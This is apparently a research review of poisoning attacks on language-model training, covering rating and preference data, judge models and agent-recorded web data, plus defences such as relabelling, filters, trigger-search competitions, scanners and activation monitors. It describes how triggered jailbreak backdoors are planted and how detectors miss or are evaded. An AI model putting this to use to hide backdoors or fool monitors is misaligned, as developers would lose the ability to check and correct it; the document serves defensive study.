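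In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that in this supply chain for coding agents, poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's computer. A checkpoint gives its publisher more control than a dataset, because the publisher has already trained the model and can prepare the backdoor to survive further training, as Zhan and colleagues showed. These attacks target particular actions by coding agents, whereas a checkpoint that complied with every harmful request after a trigger would have to retain a more general behaviour through the same training.

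### Users who only give ratings

Some developers also train on ratings from ordinary users, who are far more numerous than annotators. A user writes the prompt and rates the answer as good or bad, but cannot write the answer. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ratings alone could plant false claims and bad habits in a model. The simulated attacker words her prompts so that the model sometimes gives the answer she wants, then rates those answers as good.

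In most of their experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, with KTO, which learns from such ratings. The training set had 2,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. They tested the model with open questions and with multiple-choice questions that offered a correct answer and the attacker's. For comparison, they also gave the attacker direct control of the data, so she could pair a plain question with a false answer.

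| Planted content | Attacker controls | Method | Multiple choice | Open answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented entities | Nothing (before the attack) | – | 5% | – |
| Facts about invented entities | Prompt and rating | KTO | 51% to 65% | No clear effect |
| False claims | Prompt, answer and rating | KTO | 97% | 93% |
| Facts about invented entities | Prompt and rating | DPO | 11% | 5% |
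| Fake financial news | Prompt and rating | KTO | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code | Prompt and rating | KTO | 53% | 60% |

The paper's wording leaves unclear whether the 11% under DPO is the rate itself or the increase over the untuned model. On either reading, the effect is much weaker than under KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. They argue that preference training in general is vulnerable, not just one loss function. The DPO result supports this only in that the effect did not disappear.

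The open answers matter more than the multiple-choice results because they are closer to how people use a chatbot. For invented facts and fake news, ratings had no clear effect on the open answers with up to 2,000 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the planted content appeared in 16% of answers. With direct control, 200 examples were enough to make it appear in 93%. A user can also ask a plain question, but the model will usually answer it correctly, so she has no false answer to reward.

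Insecure code was the exception. The attack trained the model to skip a security check when connecting to a website, and the model did so in most of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues suspect that making a model favour a behaviour it can already produce is easier than teaching it a new claim. Compliance with harmful requests might be more like the insecure code, since a model trained to refuse can often still write the harmful answer.

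But a user who wanted to plant a jailbreak would have to get the model to write harmful answers before she could reward them. In tests of the prompts alone, Zephyr produced the planted statement 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5 7B 47% and GPT-5 43%, but a model has little reason to refuse those statements. A safety-trained model would produce harmful answers much less often, and an attacker who could reliably get them would already have an ordinary jailbreak. She might still want a backdoor, because it could keep working after the developer fixed the original weakness.

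Poor transfer to plain questions would matter less to a jailbreak attacker, who wants the effect only when her own trigger is present. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study wanted the false claim to appear when other people asked about the subject without the attacker's original wording. Hillel and colleagues did not test a jailbreak trigger, so their study neither establishes nor rules out a universal backdoor from user ratings.

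The study also has some evidence on whether the poison's effect depends on the share or the number of poisoned examples. With 100 poisoned examples about financial news among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number matters most, and suggest that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the poison because that feedback is about other things.

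This study resembles human feedback more closely than the pre-training experiments of Souly and colleagues do, but it differs from the missing test of a jailbreak backdoor. It used single ratings and no trigger. Its clean data came from a general collection of instructions and answers that did not contradict the planted claims, whereas honest feedback on harmful requests would contradict a jailbreak. It also used a multiple-choice measure, which overstated the effect on open answers.

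If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned ratings rather than their share of the data, the huge volume of feedback on a popular product would protect it less than one might expect. A person can give a few hundred ratings in an evening. But the experiment tested poisoned shares only down to about 1%, and one user's ratings would usually be a far smaller share than that. Developers also need not train on every rating they receive.

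### When a model or a program does the judging

Developers can also have another model compare the answers, often under written instructions, so that the person who writes the prompt does not choose the label. If she adds a trigger to a harmful request, a reliable judge model still labels the refusal as better, as an honest person would. The resulting pair trains the chatbot to refuse even when the trigger is present.

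The weak point is then the judge model. If it has a backdoor, it can favour the harmful answer whenever the trigger appears, with no honest labels to contradict it. An attacker might plant the backdoor by poisoning the judge's preference data, or by publishing a model that the developer adopts as its judge. Rando and Tramèr corrupted their reward model with 212 poisoned pairs, which suggests that poisoning the judge's preference data need not take many pairs either. The attacker would still have to get prompts with the trigger into the training set, and under PPO the chatbot would still have to produce harmful answers. She could also try to write prompts that mislead a judge that has no backdoor, since the judge reads the prompts too.

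Models increasingly write training examples too. When a developer records an agent's actions on websites as training data, a malicious page could contain instructions that cause the agent to take bad actions. Unless the developer filters these out, they enter the fine-tuning set. Someone who can only post on the web could then influence fine-tuning without going through pre-training.

Training with automatic checks, as in GRPO with rule-based rewards, uses no human labels. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that this keeps an attacker out, but they assume that the developer controls the whole training run and trusts the computers it uses. Blagoev and colleagues have shown that an attacker can poison GRPO in decentralised training, where untrusted machines generate some of the answers.

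Even a centralised training run needs prompts, programs that check the answers, and often an environment, such as a simulated computer with files and tools. Developers can get any of these from outside suppliers. A supplier who writes both the task and its checker controls the prompt and the reward, and could make the reward depend on a trigger. An attacker who only offers an outside tool, as in Zhang's experiments, does not need to control the prompt or the reward.

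Automatic checks probably reduce exposure to jailbreak backdoors less than they seem to, because a program can easily check the answer to a maths problem but not whether an answer is harmful. People or another model usually have to judge that. A model whose training ends with rule-based rewards may therefore still learn to refuse from preference pairs, in which case the annotators who supply those pairs can still write into its training data.

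### Known cases

Researchers made the poison behind these results themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do but not whether anyone has tried it on a commercial model. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of an earlier attack in two image datasets and found none. Microsoft has not observed attackers using Lazarus. Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research is a reason to prepare but that its framing "gets ahead of the evidence".

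Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at IAPS, an AI policy institute, warns against reading much into a short list of known cases, because the most successful sabotage stays secret. Victims are reluctant to admit it, and attackers have no reason to advertise it. This applies especially to a jailbreak trigger, which is useful only while the developer doesn't know about it. A case that became public would most likely be one that had failed or been leaked.

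The lack of public cases is weak evidence that preference data is safe. It doesn't suggest that attacks are happening either, since attackers may have easier options. An ordinary jailbreak requires no access to training, and anyone can start looking for one as soon as the model is released. An annotator planting a backdoor has to act months earlier, without knowing whether the developer will use her preference pairs, which training method it will choose, or how later training will affect the backdoor.

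### How safe private data is

Privately curated post-training data is safe only to the extent that the people who write it and their employers are trustworthy, or that the developer checks their work. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* treats post-training data as safe because developers usually curate it privately. This keeps out strangers, who are by far the largest group of possible attackers, but the developer pays many of the remaining people to write prompts and supply labels, and may know little about them.

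Each poisoned example also has more effect in post-training. The 638 preference pairs that worked under DPO total about 320,000 tokens, assuming 500 tokens a pair. That is less than 1/300 of the jailbreak poison that Zhang and colleagues put into pre-training without a consistent effect.

An annotator's poison also has to survive fewer later training stages than poison posted on the web. Even a large number of web posters doesn't offset this if none of them can plant a jailbreak that survives safety training.

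For a backdoor that triggers one fixed behaviour, such as running a particular command, scraped data and human feedback are much closer as routes of attack, because poison in pre-training data can survive the later stages of training. An attacker with this goal might prefer the web if she can place enough text there, since she needs no job and can publish under a false name. The claim that scraped data is the greater danger is therefore more convincing for narrow backdoors than for universal jailbreaks.

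The risk of being identified may deter an annotator more than any limit on her access. The developer can search the preference data for every pair that contains the trigger, but only if it knows the trigger word. If it has also kept a record of who supplied each pair, it can trace those pairs to her account. Someone who uses a throwaway user account or a rented web domain runs less risk.

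## Whether the developer would notice

The people who collect the data could notice the poison, as could anyone who checks the dataset or inspects the trained model. Testing the model on ordinary prompts won't reveal the poisoning, because poisoned models behave normally without the trigger.

### A second opinion on the labels

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers, which makes poisoning harder and more visible. Honest annotators would judge the answers to most of the triggered prompts, and some might report that harmful requests keep ending in the same odd word. A developer who gives both jobs to one person can still ask a second annotator to relabel some of the pairs.

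If an attacker flipped the labels on 5% of the 42,537 harmlessness pairs, or 2,127, and the developer relabeled a random 10% of all pairs, the sample would include about 213 flipped pairs. But honest people often disagree about these answers. Bai and colleagues measured 63% agreement between researchers and crowdworkers. At that rate, a second annotator would reject 37% of the honest labels and 63% of the flipped ones.

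| | Pairs relabelled | Second annotator disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 4,041 | 1,495 |
| Flipped labels | 213 | 134 |
| Total | 4,254 | 1,629 |

Without poison, the developer would expect about 1,574 disagreements, and chance often moves that count by 30 or more. The 55 disagreements that the poison adds are easy to miss, especially if the developer doesn't know the normal rate in advance. Only 8% of the disagreements come from flipped labels, and discarding every disagreement would lower the poisoning rate from 5% to 4.9%.

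Relabelling every pair and keeping only those on which both annotators agree would do more, but it would discard 38% of the data and still leave 787 flipped pairs, or 3% of what remained. That is below the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed under PPO, but above the 1.5% (638 pairs) that was enough for Sanderson and colleagues under DPO.

The 10% sample becomes much more useful if the developer has recorded who supplied each pair. If one annotator supplied all the poison and nothing else, second annotators would reject about 134 of her 213 sampled labels, compared with about 79 for an honest colleague with the same number of pairs. Such a gap would almost never arise by chance. A worker who misread the instruction to pick the more harmful answer would also produce reversed labels, but a strange word shared by all of one worker's prompts would be much harder to explain innocently. The comparison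 gets weaker if many people share the poisoning. With 50 poisoners, the sample would contain only about four poisoned pairs from each.

Developers may not have such records. Fu and colleagues note that those who get preference data from human annotators or another company's model usually lack the data's full history.

### Filters for the finished dataset

A developer can't just delete harmful text from safety data, because unpoisoned pairs also contain harmful prompts and often contrast a harmful answer with a safer one. A poisoned pair differs only in its trigger and reversed label.

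Pathmanathan and colleagues tested filters based on methods for finding poison in image datasets. They ran the filters on preference data in which 5% of the pairs carried a trigger and a flipped label.

| Filter | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Pairs whose internal representations stand out along the main direction of variation | Poisoned and clean pairs did not separate |
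| Gradient clustering | Small groups of pairs that change the model in an unusual way | Clusters made up mostly of poison held only one to five pairs |
| High loss | The 10% of pairs that the model fits worst | Missed most of the poison |
| Low loss | The pairs that the model fits best | Caught 60% of the poison chosen by DPO score, but was ineffective against random poison |

These results show how much of the poison each filter found, but not how much filtering weakened the backdoor. That effect can be roughly estimated for the low-loss filter, which caught 60% of the poison and left about 850 chosen pairs, or 2% of the original dataset. In the same researchers' experiments, chosen poison at 1% worked about as well as random poison at 4%, so even the most successful filter would probably not have stopped the attack.

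The high-loss filter relies on wrong labels being hard for a model to fit. A trigger makes poisoned labels easy to fit, because all the pairs that contain it are wrong in the same way. Ordinary disagreements between annotators have no such marker, so this filter probably removes honest but unusual judgements and leaves the poison in place.

Pathmanathan and colleagues did not test searching the dataset word by word, which could work well against a simple trigger. A clean reward model agrees with about 74% of honest labels, so it should agree with only about 26% of flipped ones. If the attacker has poisoned 0.5% of the data, the trigger appears in 212 pairs, and the clean reward model would agree with about 55 of their labels, compared with about 157 if the labels were honest. A developer could run this comparison for every word in the dataset without knowing the trigger.

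The developer might even be able to use a poisoned reward model for this search by deleting the word before scoring each pair, since Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models were as accurate as clean ones when the trigger was absent. The search would work less well if the trigger were a common phrase that also occurs in honest prompts, or something like the angry tone that Dutta and colleagues used.

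A developer who trains a test model on one suspicious batch of data could miss a backdoor, because Clarke and colleagues found some that appeared only when the poisoned data was mixed with clean data.

### How web data compares

People can read a whole preference dataset. At one minute per pair, the 42,537 harmlessness pairs would take about 700 hours. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 2,500 working years to read the 100 billion tokens that Zhang and colleagues used for pre-training, and commercial corpora are far larger. Developers therefore have to rely on automatic filters for pre-training data. They also can't check a web author's text against other people's work on the same task, as they can with an annotator's labels.

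However, jailbreak poison is harder to spot in preference data than in a web corpus. A dialogue in which an assistant complies with a harmful request is normal in a safety dataset but unusual on a web page, so a filter for harmful text could remove it from a web corpus without losing much useful data. Such a filter would miss poison that looks harmless, such as text praising one company over another.

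### Losses that expect wrong labels

A developer who can't find the wrong labels might choose a training method that tolerates them. One such method is rDPO, a variant of DPO that assumes every label is wrong with the same small probability $\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ is the implicit score of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\Delta)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

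The first term is DPO's loss, scaled up slightly. The second subtracts a small part of the loss the pair would have with the opposite label. If errors are random and occur at rate $\varepsilon$, their effects cancel out on average, and the model learns as if every label were correct.

This cancellation needs correct labels on similar pairs, but none of the triggered pairs has a correct label. At the start of training, when $\Delta=0$, DPO pushes the model towards the recorded label with a strength of 0.5 (omitting the factor $\beta$). For rDPO with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the strength is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. So rDPO pushes the model harder than DPO does towards every recorded label, including the flipped ones.

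This helps explain why rDPO gave so little protection in Fu and colleagues' tests. They describe it as more vulnerable than DPO, but it was more vulnerable only for helpfulness, and only by half a point. Other losses that assume random errors should have the same weakness.

### A competition to find the trigger

If the poison gets through training, the developer can still look for the trigger in the finished model. Rando and colleagues tested how well this works in a competition at the SaTML 2024 conference, using five LLaMA-2 7B chatbots, each with its own trigger. Teams submitted one string of 5 to 15 tokens per model. The organisers added each string to all 2,300 questions in a private test set, and a clean reward model scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. A team's total was the sum of its five average scores.

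There were twelve valid entries. The table compares the best three with the planted triggers.

| Model | No trigger | Planted trigger | TML | Krystof Mitka | Cod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −5.1 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 | −4.8 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 | −4.9 |
| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 12.0 | −37.7 | −33.4 | −29.7 | −20.4 |

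The winning team, TML, achieved 91% of the drop in score that the planted triggers caused. Krystof Mitka achieved 84% and Cod 65%, and five of the twelve entries achieved less than a quarter. Mitka found the exact trigger for model 4 and all but the final exclamation mark of the trigger for model 5.

Both leading entries assumed that training changes the embeddings of trigger tokens (the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model) more than those of other tokens. All five chatbots came from the same base model, so the teams could compare each token's embedding across them. For four of the models, TML narrowed about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates. It then started from random five-token strings, replaced one token at a time, and kept each change that made the answers more harmful. With 62 candidates, about 900 million five-token strings are possible, compared with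 more than $10^{22}$ for the full vocabulary.

Cod searched for strings that made the opening words of harmful answers more likely. It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best strings found so far. Because Cod did not compare the models, its result is probably a better guide to what a developer with a single suspect model could achieve.

The teams had a lot of help. They knew that every model had a trigger and what it did, and they had a clean reward model for testing their guesses. A month before the deadline, the organisers also revealed that no trigger contained a space and that some were readable English. At the 25% poisoning rate, the trigger tokens appeared in training far more often than they would in a minimal attack. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a defender is unlikely to have several such closely related models, and they suggest testing the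 methods at lower poisoning rates.

All five models in the competition were poisoned, so it could not measure false alarms, which could be common in a search of this kind. TML's string for model 4 produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger but shared no tokens with it. It may have been an ordinary jailbreak that would also work on an unpoisoned model. A developer who finds a string that switches off refusals would have to try it on a model trained without the suspect data before concluding that someone had planted it.

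### Scanners that assume less

Newer methods try to detect a backdoor without knowing what it does. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that relies partly on the fact that poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples they were trained on. The scanner first gives the model the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data, including poisoned examples (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). The scanner then extracts suspicious strings from these fragments and ranks them by how they affect the model. When a prompt contains a real trigger, the model tends to focus on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less varied.

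The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Microsoft reports that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, and that a single token is enough in some models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also draw harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

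According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about one time in twenty.

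The 88% also comes from tests on a different kind of backdoor. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, but a universal jailbreak needs a different response to each request. The closest test used backdoors that made models write insecure code, which also varies from prompt to prompt. In that test, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of the six models.

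The training method may also affect how much the scanner can extract. Under DPO, the model trains directly on the poisoned answers and might memorise them. Under PPO with clean SFT data, it never trains on those answers, although it may see the triggered prompts, so there could be less to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoored model they had trained with SFT.

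Their own method doesn't require the suspect model to have memorised the poison. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not what it does after a trigger that those prompts don't contain. The prompts on which the copy and the suspect then differ most are clues to the hidden behaviour.

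Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on two of the competition's models, which their paper describes as poisoned through DPO, although the organisers say they used RLHF. They ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed. The rankings scored 0.88 and 0.91 on a scale where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first, compared with about 0.31 for a random order. Such a ranking helps an investigator choose which prompts to examine first, but it doesn't identify the trigger or establish whether the model is poisoned. It may also be less useful for a jailbreak than for other backdoors, because differences in safety training can also make two models respond differently to harmful requests.

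Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's treatment of each token and compares this with the changes in a handful of clean models fine-tuned from the same base. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger, and the method flagged none of six clean models. The main tests used two models with fewer than 400 million parameters and a synthetic task in which the trigger made the model agree with a user's wrong answer. Khilar also shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

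It is doubtful that reading the weights would work on large models. Khilar cites earlier research in which one such method perfectly separated poisoned models from clean ones at 1.5 billion parameters, but did only moderately better than chance at 7 billion. The US government's TrojAI programme also concluded that weight analysis works best on small models.

In theory, an annotator's backdoor should be easier to find than one planted by someone who controls the weights. Khilar describes cryptographic results showing that a person who constructs certain networks directly can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection would reveal. An annotator can't construct the network, so she depends on the model learning the trigger from examples. Khilar cites an argument that any trigger a model can learn this way can also be reconstructed from its weights. The argument doesn't include an estimate of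 how much work that would take in a commercial model.

A developer worried about jailbreak backdoors knows what the hidden behaviour would be, which is an advantage over these general scanners. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to look for triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, instead of an arbitrary string. They call their results preliminary and have stopped working on the problem.

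### Removing or containing a backdoor

Once a developer has found the trigger or the poisoned data, removing the backdoor can be easy. Fu and colleagues tested two ways of removing their narrow backdoors, which made a model mention a chosen name. They trained the model either to give normal answers to triggered prompts or to unlearn the poisoned answers. In one test, a backdoored Llama 3 8B mentioned a chosen politician in 7,397 of 8,552 answers. That fell to 18 after the first method and none after the second, compared with 36 for a clean model. The first method requires the trigger and the second requires the poisoned data, so a developer who has found neither can't use them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, a more specialised method that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the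 trigger.

A developer can also watch for the backdoor while people use the model. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations have detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with a reported score above 99% on a scale where 50% is chance. It is unclear whether such classifiers would also detect jailbreak backdoors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger makes the model's internal representation of a harmful request closely resemble that of a harmless one.

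A separate classifier that reads only the finished answers would avoid this problem, because whether an answer is harmful doesn't depend on whether the prompt contained a trigger. But the developer also has to train that classifier on data, and Bowers and colleagues found that about 32 poisoned examples were enough to compromise such a classifier.
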